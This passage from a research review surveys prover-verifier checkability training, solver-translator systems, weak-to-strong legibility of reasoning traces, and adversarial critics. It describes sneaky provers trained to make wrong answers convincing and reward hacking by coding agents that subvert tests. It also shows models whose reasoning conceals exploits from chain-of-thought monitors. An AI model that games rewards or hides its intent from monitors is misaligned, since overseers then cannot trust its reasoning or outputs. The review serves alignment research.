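The error guarantee holds only if *c* is a lower limit that applies whatever the model writes, including text designed to cause slips. Estimating *c* would require a large test of people checking sneaky solutions, with the rounds shuffled and some answers shown without working. The ten-person pilot is the closest to such a test, and no later work on prover-verifier training appears to have used human checkers. Kim and Lee judged the legibility of their trained model's solutions by reading examples, and they list human evaluation as future work.

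## The accuracy cost and the attempt to remove it with a translator

In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the baseline rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues use the term *legibility tax* for the accuracy a model loses when training rewards it for solutions that are checkable as well as correct.

The name "legibility tax" adapts *alignment tax*, an older term for any extra cost of making an AI system behave as people intend. Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, divided that cost into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model, a development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. The legibility tax is a performance tax. Performance taxes can be negative, since alignment training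 has sometimes raised models' scores on standard tests.

Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra compute a model needs at inference to recover the performance it lost. If a model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Suppose a checkable prover solves 60% of problems and its baseline solves 80%. If the prover's attempts were independent and a verifier could always pick out a correct one, two attempts would solve 1 − 0.4² = 84% of problems, so the tax would be about 100%. In practice it would probably be higher, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems and no verifier chooses perfectly.

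How much tax is tolerable depends on what the model is for. Leike argues that even 10% might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival's less aligned model. He thinks a model costing 10 or even 100 times as much to run could be acceptable for alignment research, where AI systems don't face that competition.

### How much accuracy OpenAI's prover lost

Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the baseline's at 80%. OpenAI says the helpful prover got half of the "performance boost" that training on correctness alone gave. The two accounts agree if the untrained prover solved about 40% of the problems. By Kim and Lee's figures, the helpful prover gave twice as many wrong answers as the baseline.

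The gap shrank during training as the helpful prover became more accurate, and more rounds might have reduced it further.

The size of the accuracy gap also depends on when the baseline's training stops. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that stopping earlier would have given them a less accurate model that was easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The published results don't compare the two kinds of training at equal accuracy, which would show whether the verifier was needed. If the baseline's solutions were already hard to check when it reached 60% accuracy, then training with the verifier helped. Otherwise, stopping early would have worked as well.

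### Why the checkable prover was less accurate

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have limited the prover's accuracy by having the verifier judge the same text the prover uses to work out its answer. Working that helps the prover can make a solution harder to read. The baseline, for example, learned to solve each question in several ways. This may have helped it notice when its results disagreed, but it also gave readers more to get through. A prover that has to convince a small verifier may have to give up habits like this.

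The reward may also contribute to the loss of accuracy. Suppose the prover solves a hard problem correctly once in eight attempts, and that solution is awkwardly written. Correctness-only training would reward only that solution. The signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward would instead give it −1 if it scores below average, the same as an unconvincing wrong solution.

Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that the helpful prover slipped near the end of each round because it shared weights with the sneaky prover, so the shared weights may account for part of the tax. They did not run an experiment to separate these causes. But when they used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were hard to read, yet it performed strongly even though one model still played both roles. Sharing weights therefore doesn't seem enough to prevent high accuracy. The need to satisfy a much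 weaker verifier probably matters more, which favors the explanation that one text has to serve two purposes. The comparison is rough because the prover probably also learns more about which answers are right from a larger verifier's scores.

### A fixed solver and a translator

If accuracy and checkability conflict because one text has to serve both, an obvious remedy is to write two texts. Kirchner and colleagues proposed training one model to get the right answer, with no restrictions on its working, then training another to turn that working into a solution that people can check.

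Kim and Lee built a system of this kind in February 2026 and called the training a *decoupled prover-verifier game*. They first train a *solver* only for correctness, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then freeze the solver and collect 16 of its solutions to each training problem. A second model, the *translator*, takes a problem and one of these solutions and rewrites the solution.

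The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must write a convincing solution that ends in the solver's answer, whether or not it is right. In the sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. The training rounds otherwise follow OpenAI's procedure.

The translator is prompted to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward for faithfulness depends only on the final answer. A translation that replaced the solver's argument with a completely different one would still count as faithful.

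Let *s* be the solver's solution to problem *x*, and *y* the correct answer. The faithful translation is τ(*s*) and the sneaky one is τ′(*s*, *y*). The translator's reward is

*R*ₜ = ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, τ(*s*)), *f*)] + ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, τ′(*s*, *y*)), 1 − *c*)]

where *v* is the verifier's score, *f* is 1 if the faithful translation keeps the solver's answer, and *c* is 1 if the sneaky translation's answer is correct. The function *r* meets the role and score conditions of Kirchner and colleagues' theorem. The main change is in the first half of the formula, where OpenAI's version rewards the helpful prover for being correct and this one rewards the translator for agreeing with the solver.

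A translator can't correct the solver's wrong answers, so Kim and Lee leave the solver's accuracy out of their definition of completeness. They prove that the players are at a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier and translator together are complete and sound.

In the problem about Shawna's father, suppose the solver correctly gives his age as 45. The faithful translator gets the highest reward by keeping that answer and writing a solution the verifier accepts. Now suppose the solver gives 75. A sound verifier rejects every solution that ends in 75, however the translator writes it. Changing the answer to 45 might get the solution accepted, but the translator would no longer fit its role and would get a lower reward. It therefore keeps the 75. The system still gets the father's age wrong, but the verifier's rejection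 warns the user.

Most of the proof follows the earlier one. An unfaithful translator could always earn more by restoring the solver's answer, so it can't be at equilibrium. The proof also has to cover the case in which the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee point out that in this case the faithful and sneaky translators are both trying to get a wrong answer accepted, and only the verifier works against them.

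### A loss of one problem in 1,024

Kim and Lee compared this system with their rebuilt version of the ordinary game, using Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier and Llama-2-7b-chat for every other role. They trained on 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, half for the verifier and half for the other models. The second row of the table shows their results. The OpenAI figures are approximate, and the starting accuracy is inferred from the word "half" in OpenAI's description.

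| Experiment | Before training | Trained on right answers only | Ordinary game | Solver with translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 40% | about 80% | about 60% | not tried |
| Kim and Lee, 2026 | 9.6% | 57.0% | 22.3% | 56.9% |

The ordinary game lowered the accuracy of Kim and Lee's model by almost 35 points, compared with 0.1 points for the translator, a difference of one problem on the 1,024-problem test set. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

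The accuracy result is real, but it was nearly guaranteed. The prompt for the faithful role includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator can stay accurate mostly by copying a number. A translator that copied the solver's solution word for word would have scored 57.0%.

Showing that the tax is gone also requires showing that the solutions became checkable, and the evidence for that is thin. Kim and Lee had no human checkers. They don't report how many correct translations their verifier accepted or how many wrong ones it rejected, so they give no measure of completeness or soundness, the two properties in their theorem. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier became somewhat harder to fool. Their only other evidence comes from reading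 samples, where they observe that the translations became shorter and better structured.

Their library problem gives reason to doubt that shorter solutions are easier to check. It asks for the total number of books lent if 42 were lent yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. The untrained translator was wordy but kept both calculations. After eight rounds, the faithful translation, as printed, calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round followed the same two steps but gave the answer as 126.

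The right and wrong solutions have almost the same working, and the difference comes from an addition that neither one shows. A reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and then add up the numbers. The small verifier may have done this, or it may have scored short solutions higher. This is only one example, and the faithful translator may usually do better, but it shows why judging samples by how neat they look can't replace testing whether someone catches the errors.

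The solver's solution in the same example was already clear, with numbered steps and every calculation written out. A translator would be most useful for solutions like those OpenAI's baseline eventually wrote, which people could hardly understand. If this example is typical, Kim and Lee's translator was never tested on such solutions. They would be much harder to translate, and a translator that couldn't follow one might have to solve the problem again or invent a justification for the answer.

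### An ordinary game that did unusually badly

The comparison also makes the translator look better than it should, because the ordinary game performed worse here than it had at OpenAI. OpenAI's prover kept about half the gain from correctness-only training, while Kim and Lee's kept only 12.7 of 47.4 points, or about 27%.

Their starting model may be part of the reason. It solved fewer than one problem in ten, so a batch of four attempts at a problem, the number they used for the solver and translator, would usually contain no correct solution. (If every problem were equally hard, this would happen in about two-thirds of batches at the start.) A model trained only on correctness learns nothing from such a batch, because all four rewards are zero. A reward based on the verifier's scores still separates the four wrong solutions by how they are written, so early training may have taught the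 prover more about style than about mathematics. OpenAI's stronger prover would have produced such batches less often.

Kim and Lee think another main cause of the tax could be that their ordinary prover had to write its final solution without reasoning privately first. Their experiment both adds a separate model and gives the system somewhere to work before it writes for the verifier. To separate the effects of these changes, one could let a single prover reason in a scratchpad, show the verifier only the solution that follows, and measure how much accuracy the prover loses.

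Reasoning models already do something like this: they write a long chain of thought before their final response, and the two sometimes differ strikingly. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then write a perfectly coherent final response. One model can evidently work in one style and present its answer in another, so a separate translator may not be necessary.

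The models in this experiment are also small and old. They are enough to show that training is stable, but a stronger translator might write better justifications or find subtler ways to make a wrong answer convincing.

Even if the translations turn out to be easier to check, the system still has an alignment tax. It writes every solution twice with models of the same size, so it could use roughly twice as much computing as the solver alone, or less if the translations are short. In Leike's terms, that is a tax of up to about 100%. Many users would prefer this to losing 20 points of accuracy, particularly if they need to check only some of the answers and can skip translating the rest.

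### What the translator learns when the solver is wrong

After training, the solver still got 43% of the test problems wrong. How the translator handles those wrong answers matters a great deal, because a checker needs to catch them.

In the theoretical game, the faithful translator earns more for a more convincing translation even when the solver is wrong. The reward Kim and Lee used in training is meant to discourage this. The translator writes four versions of each solver solution. An above-average version earns its standardized score (its distance from the average of the four, divided by their spread) if the solver is right, and loses that amount if the solver is wrong. But a version that misses the role or scores no better than average gets a flat −2 whether the solver is right or wrong.

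Suppose four faithful translations get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Verifier's score | Standardized score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

In the last column, the most convincing version of the wrong answer loses 1.34, but the two unconvincing versions lose 2. The same pattern would hold with other numbers. Among four standardized scores, none can be higher than about 1.73, so an above-average translation of a wrong answer never gets less than about −1.73 and always does better than a translation that makes the error easy to see.

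The training algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three. The most convincing version's reward of −1.34 is slightly better than the others' average of −1.48, so training makes it a little more likely. The second version becomes much more likely because its reward of −0.45 is well above the others' average of −1.78. The two unconvincing versions become less likely. The reversed sign discourages the translator from writing versions far more convincing than its average, but the flat penalty still pushes it away from unconvincing translations of wrong answers.

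OpenAI's SRC reward, by contrast, penalizes the helpful prover's most convincing errors most heavily. This may be one reason OpenAI's contractors could catch the prover's remaining mistakes, and Kim and Lee's translator might not provide the same benefit.

The verifier offers some protection because translations of wrong answers enter its training data labeled "incorrect", so it can learn to reject them in the next round. But people who read the translations get no such training. If the translator has learned to present right and wrong answers equally well, its solutions could be pleasant to read and still mislead people whenever the solver is wrong.

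A simple change would be to give below-average translations of wrong answers a reward of 0 instead of −2. An unconvincing translation of a wrong answer would then get a higher reward than a convincing one. The translator still wouldn't be told whether the solver was right, but it would benefit from spotting a faulty step and leaving it easy to see. It is an open question whether a translator no stronger than the solver could do this.

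### Keeping the verifier's reward away from the reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues give another reason for using a translator, which would apply even without a legibility tax. They warn that training pressure on a model's chain of thought could encourage the model to hide its intentions.

A chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing as well as how it reached an answer. In one set of experiments, OpenAI used a second model to monitor coding agents that had to make software pass its tests. The monitor read the agents' reasoning along with their actions and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. If training rewards reasoning for looking acceptable, a model can earn that reward by no longer planning to cheat or by continuing to cheat without writing about it, and the reward is the same in both cases.

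In 2026, Korbak, Carroll, Baker and colleagues reaffirmed OpenAI's commitment not to directly optimize the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. In the 2024 form of checkability training, the verifier scores the prover's only written reasoning, so the training would seem to conflict with that commitment if OpenAI applied it to such a model's chain of thought. With a translator, the verifier's reward affects only the translation, not the solver's reasoning.

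However, experiments from 2026 suggest that a model's reasoning can become less informative even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards that depended only on the models' outputs. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favored answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write far too much, while their reasoning mainly discussed staying within the limit. On average, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited a flawed reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, gave full reward to any negative answer in a mathematics task, and the model wrote reasoning that looked genuine, then gave a negative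 number. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the reasoning more misleading. But when they also rewarded reasoning that made the model's own output more predictable, the monitor stayed accurate and the model exploited the flawed reward much less. Rewarding the reasoning can therefore make it more or less informative, depending on what the reward measures.

It's hard to say which of these cases checkability training resembles. Like the harmful reward, it rewards the prover for satisfying another model. But the helpful prover earns a positive reward only if its answer is also correct, and the verifier keeps learning from solutions that earlier verifiers wrongly accepted. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether readers could catch wrong answers, not whether the prover's reasoning concealed anything about its aims, and a model has little to conceal when it solves grade-school arithmetic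 problems.

Anyone who uses a translator would still need to keep and monitor the solver's original working. The translation is meant to show why an answer is right, so it could give a sound justification for an answer the solver found by cheating.

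## Whether weak models can follow strong models' reasoning in harder subjects

A weaker model can monitor a solver's original working only if it can follow that working. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested whether weaker models can do this on problems much harder than grade-school arithmetic. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought, or *reasoning traces*, from 12 open models. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), the logic questions of the LSAT (the American law-school admission test) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

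None of the 12 models had been trained for checkability or anything similar, so any differences in legibility are by-products of other training. The study therefore shows how easy the models' reasoning is to follow without such training, but not how easy training could make it.

### Transfer utility

If a trace spells out its working, a weaker model should be able to continue it from partway through and finish the problem. Roytburg and colleagues took traces that reached the right answer, cut them after every three sentences, and had a weak model continue from each cut. They mainly used Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion).

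*First-order transfer utility* is the weak model's average accuracy over the whole length of the trace. Divide the trace into *B* equal stretches, and let *a*ᵦ be the weak model's accuracy when the cut falls in stretch *b*. Then

*TU*₁ = (1/*B*) Σ *a*ᵦ

The study used 50 stretches, but three cuts are enough to show how it works.

| Trace | 20% shown | 50% shown | 100% shown | First-order transfer utility |
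|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | 67% |
| B | wrong | wrong | right | 33% |
| C | right | wrong | right | 67% |

Trace A scores higher than trace B because it becomes useful earlier. In trace C, the weak model finds the answer early but can no longer follow the reasoning after seeing more of the trace.

*Second-order transfer utility* measures how scattered the points where a weak model first succeeds are across a model's traces. It is the entropy −Σ *p*ᵦ log *p*ᵦ, where *p*ᵦ is the share of traces in which the weak model first succeeds in stretch *b*. The first successes above come at 50%, 100% and 20%, giving an entropy of about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three traces. If all three came at 50%, the entropy would be zero.

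This second measure is hard to interpret because it correlates so strongly with trace length (−0.91). The way the traces are cut may partly explain this correlation. The first cut comes 1% of the way through a 300-sentence trace but 25% of the way through a 12-sentence one. A problem that the weak model could have solved unaided will therefore fall in the first stretch of every long trace, but in various places in short ones.

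Even the first-order measure captures only part of what makes reasoning readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the answer. Transfer utility is closer to coverage, but with a weak model in place of the person.

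### Accuracy and length

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th in transfer utility. The table gives averages over the three subjects for six of the models. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Accuracy | First-order transfer utility | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 43% | 1,462 |
| Kimi-K2 | 70% | 61% | 4,312 |
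| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 57% | 4,767 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 42% | 960 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 60% | 5,716 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 45% | 686 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). They conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weaker ones.

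The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks because it pools 36 points, one for each model in each subject. The strong models were much more accurate on MATH than on GPQA, while the weak models benefited more from the GPQA traces, and this difference between subjects makes the pooled correlation more negative. Within each subject, the correlation calculated from the published averages is about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With only 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero. GPT-OSS-120B is still an example of a trade-off between accuracy and transfer utility, but Kimi-K2 was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, so a general trade-off is doubtful.

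A limit of 8,192 tokens per response may also have exaggerated the trade-off by penalizing models that write long responses. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and scored 29%, barely better than guessing among four options. It probably hit the limit on many questions.

Length correlates much more clearly with transfer utility (+0.68). Because the cuts are proportional, a longer trace gives the weak model more text at every stage. A fifth of OpenReasoning-32B's average MATH trace is about 890 tokens, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire average trace of 581. When Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of transfer utility that length predicts, the ranking still resembled the original across all subjects (0.73), but much less on MATH alone (0.41).

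Transfer utility does not penalize length, but a person checking a solution has to read all of it. OpenAI's contractors had 45 seconds per solution and would have struggled to read 4,000 tokens of thorough working in that time.

### Finishing a solution by copying the answer

A weak model can also succeed because the trace already contains the answer. In the traces Roytburg and colleagues studied, the answer typically first appeared almost nine-tenths of the way through, though in 10% to 16% of traces it appeared before the halfway point. When they excluded every case where the trace was cut off after the answer, the rankings mostly held. But Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so much of its apparent helpfulness came from stating answers early.

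*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what weaker models use from a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers took traces from three stronger models, cut each trace into ten parts, and gave four weaker models increasing amounts of it. The weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first.

On AIME competition problems, when the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 of the unfinished traces that had helped the models reach these earlier answers. About half set up a useful approach, such as an equation or a division into cases, and about half gave concrete intermediate results.

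Results differed in other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge, even when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 64.4% of their first correct answers came before the trace gave the answer. These models already differed in accuracy before reading any of the trace, so much of their success came from what they knew. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about matching people to houses, pets and other attributes, each answer has many parts. Models that had to answer immediately first succeeded when an average of 82.8% of those parts had appeared in the trace, compared with 37.7% for models that could keep reasoning.

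Roytburg and colleagues let their weak models continue for up to 1,024 tokens, so copying probably explains less of their results than it would if the models had to answer immediately. But neither group asked the weaker model at this stage to decide whether the trace was right. Agreement among several weak models doesn't settle whether it was right either. Cheng and colleagues had four weaker models answer AIME problems immediately at successive cuts in the trace, and waited until all four gave the same answer at two cuts in a row. In 91.7% of these agreements, the trace had already stated the correct answer, so the weaker models were mostly repeating what they had read.

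### Catching errors in mathematics, logic and science

Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which weak models acted as verifiers. Each verifier read a problem and a complete trace, then replied "yes" if the reasoning was fully correct and "no" if it found a mistake. Some of the wrong traces were natural failures on problems that most of the strong models got wrong. To make the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one error into a correct trace and carried it through to the answer.

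*Precision* here is the share of flagged traces that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong traces that the verifier flags. Low recall is a failure of soundness, and low precision, or many false alarms, is a problem for completeness. The table gives the results for Phi-3-Mini. Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's accuracy on right traces and its accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%. The last three columns are rank correlations with transfer utility across 11 of the strong models.

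| Subject and errors | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Precision, controlling for length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, planted | 86.5% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| MATH, natural | 79.3% | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LSAT, planted | 64.6% | 0.82 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| LSAT, natural | 83.0% | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPQA, planted | 56.9% | 0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA, natural | 54.2% | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

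On MATH, traces that were easier to continue were also easier to check. Every trace by Kimi-K2 that Phi-3-Mini flagged in the planted test really did contain an error, whereas 14% of its flags on GPT-OSS-20B's traces were false alarms. Phi-3-Mini could do this although it solved only 21% of the problems itself, which supports the assumption that checking is easier than solving. (The 21% may be too low, because the instructions told solvers to return nothing but the final answer.)

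Phi-3-Mini flagged only 35% of the natural errors in GPT-OSS-120B's traces, compared with 85% of those in traces from QwQ-32B, a less accurate model with higher transfer utility. Subtler mistakes are a likelier explanation than less legible writing, because the verifier caught planted errors at nearly the same rate in both models' traces (77% for GPT-OSS-120B and 76% for QwQ-32B). Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger models generally make subtler mistakes.

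The smallest verifier, Llama-3.2-1B, did no better than chance on MATH and scored only 40% in the test with planted errors. In that test, it also caught fewer errors in traces with high transfer utility (−0.75). Clearer reasoning evidently doesn't help a verifier that can't do the checking at all. OpenAI saw something similar with its smallest verifier.

On LSAT problems with planted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. Phi-3-Mini caught between 24% and 42% of the planted errors, depending on which model wrote the trace, so it accepted most of the wrong solutions, even from the models whose reasoning was easiest to continue. With natural errors, the share caught rose with transfer utility, but this link disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length.

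On GPQA, all three verifiers performed close to chance, and no link with transfer utility remained after controlling for length. Kimi-K2's GPQA traces had the second-highest transfer utility of the 12 models, yet Phi-3-Mini flagged none of Kimi-K2's natural errors.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to the verifiers' lack of knowledge. A reader can redo a line of arithmetic or test a deduction against the rules of a puzzle, but can't re-derive a fact about chemistry from the page. If a trace gives the mass of an electron as 9.11 × 10⁻²⁸ kilograms instead of 9.11 × 10⁻³¹, every later calculation may still be correct, and a reader who doesn't know the constant can't find the error, however clearly the trace is written.

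The same facts explain how a trace can be easy to continue and impossible to check. A weak model that continues the trace can use the constant without knowing whether it is right, and if the trace is correct, trusting it is the best strategy. A verifier, however, has to decide whether the trace should be trusted. In checkability training, a small verifier might therefore give a prover little useful feedback on science unless it already knew the relevant facts or could look them up.

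All of these results are correlations between models that differ in many ways, a limitation noted in the study. To show that better transfer causes better checking, researchers would need to train a model for transfer and then measure how many of its errors a verifier catches.

### Rewarding reasoning that another model can finish

The first half of that experiment exists. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a model with a *transferable reward*. The model writes a full solution, the training program cuts it at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and a second model, whose weights stay fixed, continues from there. The reward is

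*R* = *a* · *R*(answer) + *R*(format) + *t* · *R*(transfer)

*R*(answer) is 1 if the first model's answer is right, *R*(transfer) is 1 if the second model's answer is right, and *R*(format) is higher when the response is properly laid out. In the main runs, *a* was 0.1 and *t* was 1. Apart from the format reward, a right answer that the second model couldn't reach earned 0.1, while a wrong answer whose opening led the second model to the right one earned 1.

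The first model was Qwen2.5-7B and the second was Qwen2.5-3B. They trained on about 3,000 of the harder MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on a single attempt, and the last row comes from repeating the experiment with two Llama models.

| Test | Before training | Right answers only | Transferable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
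| AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| GPQA | 32.4% | 33.0% | 34.8% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

With Qwen, the transferable reward improved accuracy on every test, though the AIME set has only 30 problems. Training with it took 40 steps to reach the accuracy that correctness-only training reached in 100, with about 7% more computation per step. With Llama, the transferable reward lowered single-attempt accuracy by five points. But when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, it scored 63.4%, compared with 59.8% for correctness-only training, so its errors were more frequent but less likely to outvote the correct answer.

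These results are only limited evidence about the legibility tax. They show that a reward for usable reasoning doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But this reward depends on whether a second model gets the right answer, so it mostly favors the same solutions as a reward for correctness. It may even reward good partial work that correctness-only training doesn't, such as when a model sets up a hard problem properly but makes a mistake near the end. Unlike OpenAI, Lee and colleagues used no verifier and no sneaky prover, and they didn't measure whether anyone could catch the trained model's errors.

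The reward doesn't stop a model from stating its answer early, which lets the second model simply copy it. The reward also seems to depend on how alike the two models are. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the reader, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.0%, below the 76.2% it reached when trained on correctness alone. With a Qwen reader half the size of the Llama model, accuracy was 77.6%. Roytburg and colleagues saw a similar effect without training. When they replaced Phi-3-Mini with a larger Qwen model as the reader, transfer utility on MATH rose by 33 points for traces from Qwen-based models and 24 points for the rest. If the reward is less effective with a reader from another model family, it might be even less effective with a human reader.

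Ordinary reward models, which developers train to score responses, are unlikely to measure transfer utility well. Roytburg and colleagues used three of them to score traces on 1,761 problems that all 12 strong models had solved, and the scores had almost no relation to transfer utility.

### Illegible reasoning and human readers

More worryingly, training on right answers may make reasoning unreadable to everyone. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported nonsense in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and other open models, but its evidence about R1 has not held up well.

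In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of R1 on 100 GPQA questions, using the same code but a different company to host the model. GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 2.28. No trace scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the original traces had scored 7 or more. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish. The original host had probably set the model up badly.

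Jose was convinced that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, but thought the findings about Qwen's model might be less affected. Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning could still help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help it more. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* likewise describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning with open models and limits to detecting it with language models.

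The evidence is better for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. In a discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one participant quotes it as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The participant doubts that this is an efficient private code, since it repeats words for no obvious reason, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for staying close to human language. Models like this are also the hardest to study, because most companies that sell access to them don't release the full reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues could measure transfer utility only for open models.

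They also had no human readers, and people may not like the reasoning that helps small models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, researchers trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning about the timing of events. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the highest accuracy for three of the four. But people found these traces the most tiring to read, with a median rating of 4.65 out of 5 for mental demand. Short, correct traces generated by a program were rated 2.31 and judged the clearest, but were among the least useful for training. DeepSeek-R1 also ranked third of the 12 models in transfer utility, so a reward based on what small models can continue might encourage writing that people find exhausting.

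## Later adversarial training in harder mathematics, code and search

After OpenAI's 2024 experiment, other projects applied adversarial training to harder mathematics, programming and document search. Most used it to train better critics or more accurate systems, without giving any model an incentive to write solutions that people could follow.

### A critic for single steps

In *SPC* (self-play critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that judges a solution one step at a time. Its opponent, the *sneaky generator*, rewrites a correct step from another model's solution to include a subtle mistake, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the new step, then writes a short critique and a verdict. The winner of each exchange gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1. Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

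Single steps have no answer key, so Chen and colleagues judge a step by whether the model that wrote the solution can reach the correct answer from it. The model finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered one. In the problem about Shawna's father, changing 3 × 3 = 9 to 3 × 5 = 15 would probably count, because a model that continues from 15 will reach the wrong answer, 75. Rewriting the step as 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 would not count.

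This test discards any mistake that the solver notices and repairs, so the critic trains on errors that spoil solutions. It could also let through a step that is true but sends the solver in a hopeless direction. The generator needs the test as well. When it was trained without the alterations that had failed to derail the solver, only 12.1% of its later attempts succeeded, compared with 21.5% before adversarial training.

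After two rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of human-labelled solution steps, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. It scored 84.2% on steps from GSM8K problems and 69.2% on steps from the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. The published results for two other human-labelled tests, each with half its steps wrong, list the two kinds of error separately.

| Test | Average | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
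|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before | 71.0% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| PRM800K, after | 75.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench, before | 54.9% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| DeltaBench, after | 60.5% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On PRM800K, the critic got better at both accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones. On DeltaBench, which uses the long chains of thought of reasoning models, it accepted many more correct steps but caught fewer wrong ones, so its average score rose even though its soundness fell. The DeltaBench result is more worrying because strong models now usually produce long chains of thought, and the critic had trained only on shorter solutions.

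The adversarial generator also had to be about as strong as the critic. The first-round generator beat the first-round critic in only 13.2% of games, and training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues got their best critic by pairing the same generator with the original critic, which lost 32.5% of the time. They report how often generators fooled the first two critics but not how often a new generator could fool the final one, so the paper has no equivalent of OpenAI's tests with new attackers.

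The critic can also help a model solve problems by checking each step as the model writes it. The solver gets up to five attempts to replace a rejected step. With a solver of 32 billion parameters, more than four times the critic's size, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 78.0% to 83.0%. When the solver took a majority vote over five solutions, the critic raised accuracy from 82.0% to 85.2% on MATH-500 and from 16.7% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, a gain of only two problems out of 30 on the latter.

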